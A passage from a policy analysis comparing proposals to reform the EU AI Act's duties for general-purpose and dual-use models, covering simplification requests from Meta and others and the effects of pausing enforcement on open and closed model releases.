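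| Who decides? | Open | The AI Office | Open | Willing member states, on the use of leverage | Open | The authorities that supervise AI systems |
| How do the rules change? | Open | Mainly through better enforcement | In step with the technology, by an open process | Open | Open | Lawmakers reform the Act during a pause |
| Does it need new legislation? | Almost certainly | Probably for platforms, not for developers | Not to enforce present duties | Depends on the form of the guarantee | Yes, at least for a clear power before release | Yes, to pause the Act and remove Chapter V |

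Most of the proposals' definite answers concern who acts or what procedure applies. Apart from the repeal of Chapter V, no proposal specifies what test result would allow the American company to release its model. Even the proposals that keep the Act's current trigger would not resolve its uncertainty about capable models below the compute threshold.

### Simpler procedure or fewer duties

Only Meta proposes to remove the duties on general-purpose models, but its paper also contains requests that the EU could grant while keeping them. The company wants a single point of contact for compliance, and it wants regulators and standards bodies to jointly define how serious an incident is and how fast companies must respond. It also objects that providers must keep their documentation "up-to-date" without knowing how large a change requires an update. The EU could make this duty easier to follow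 by requiring an update within, say, 30 days of any change that significantly improves a model's score on a named hacking test.

Csernatoni's common export criteria would also simplify procedure, because companies would no longer have to follow up to 27 national positions, but her licences would complicate it. The plans of CEPS and the Commission's advisers would mostly add supervision. This could make the rules clearer over time if the AI Office published its reasons, but it would not make them shorter.

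Some calls for simplification are too general to place in either group. In The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), 59 leaders from business and science ask for "binding simplification" of the EU's digital rules while protecting safety and fundamental rights. In their chapter on simplification, they ask for a single set of company rules across the EU and better treatment of employee stock options, but they name no AI Act duty to keep or drop. These changes could make it easier for a start-up to expand abroad, but the developer of a hacking model would still have to run the same tests. Signatories could therefore hold opposing views on Article 55.

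For dual-use models, a pause in enforcement would work more like a removal of duties than a way to allow time for simplification, as it is sometimes presented. A provider that released a closed model during the pause might have to test it and add safeguards once the rules returned, but people who had downloaded an open model released in the same months would keep their copies whatever lawmakers decided afterwards.
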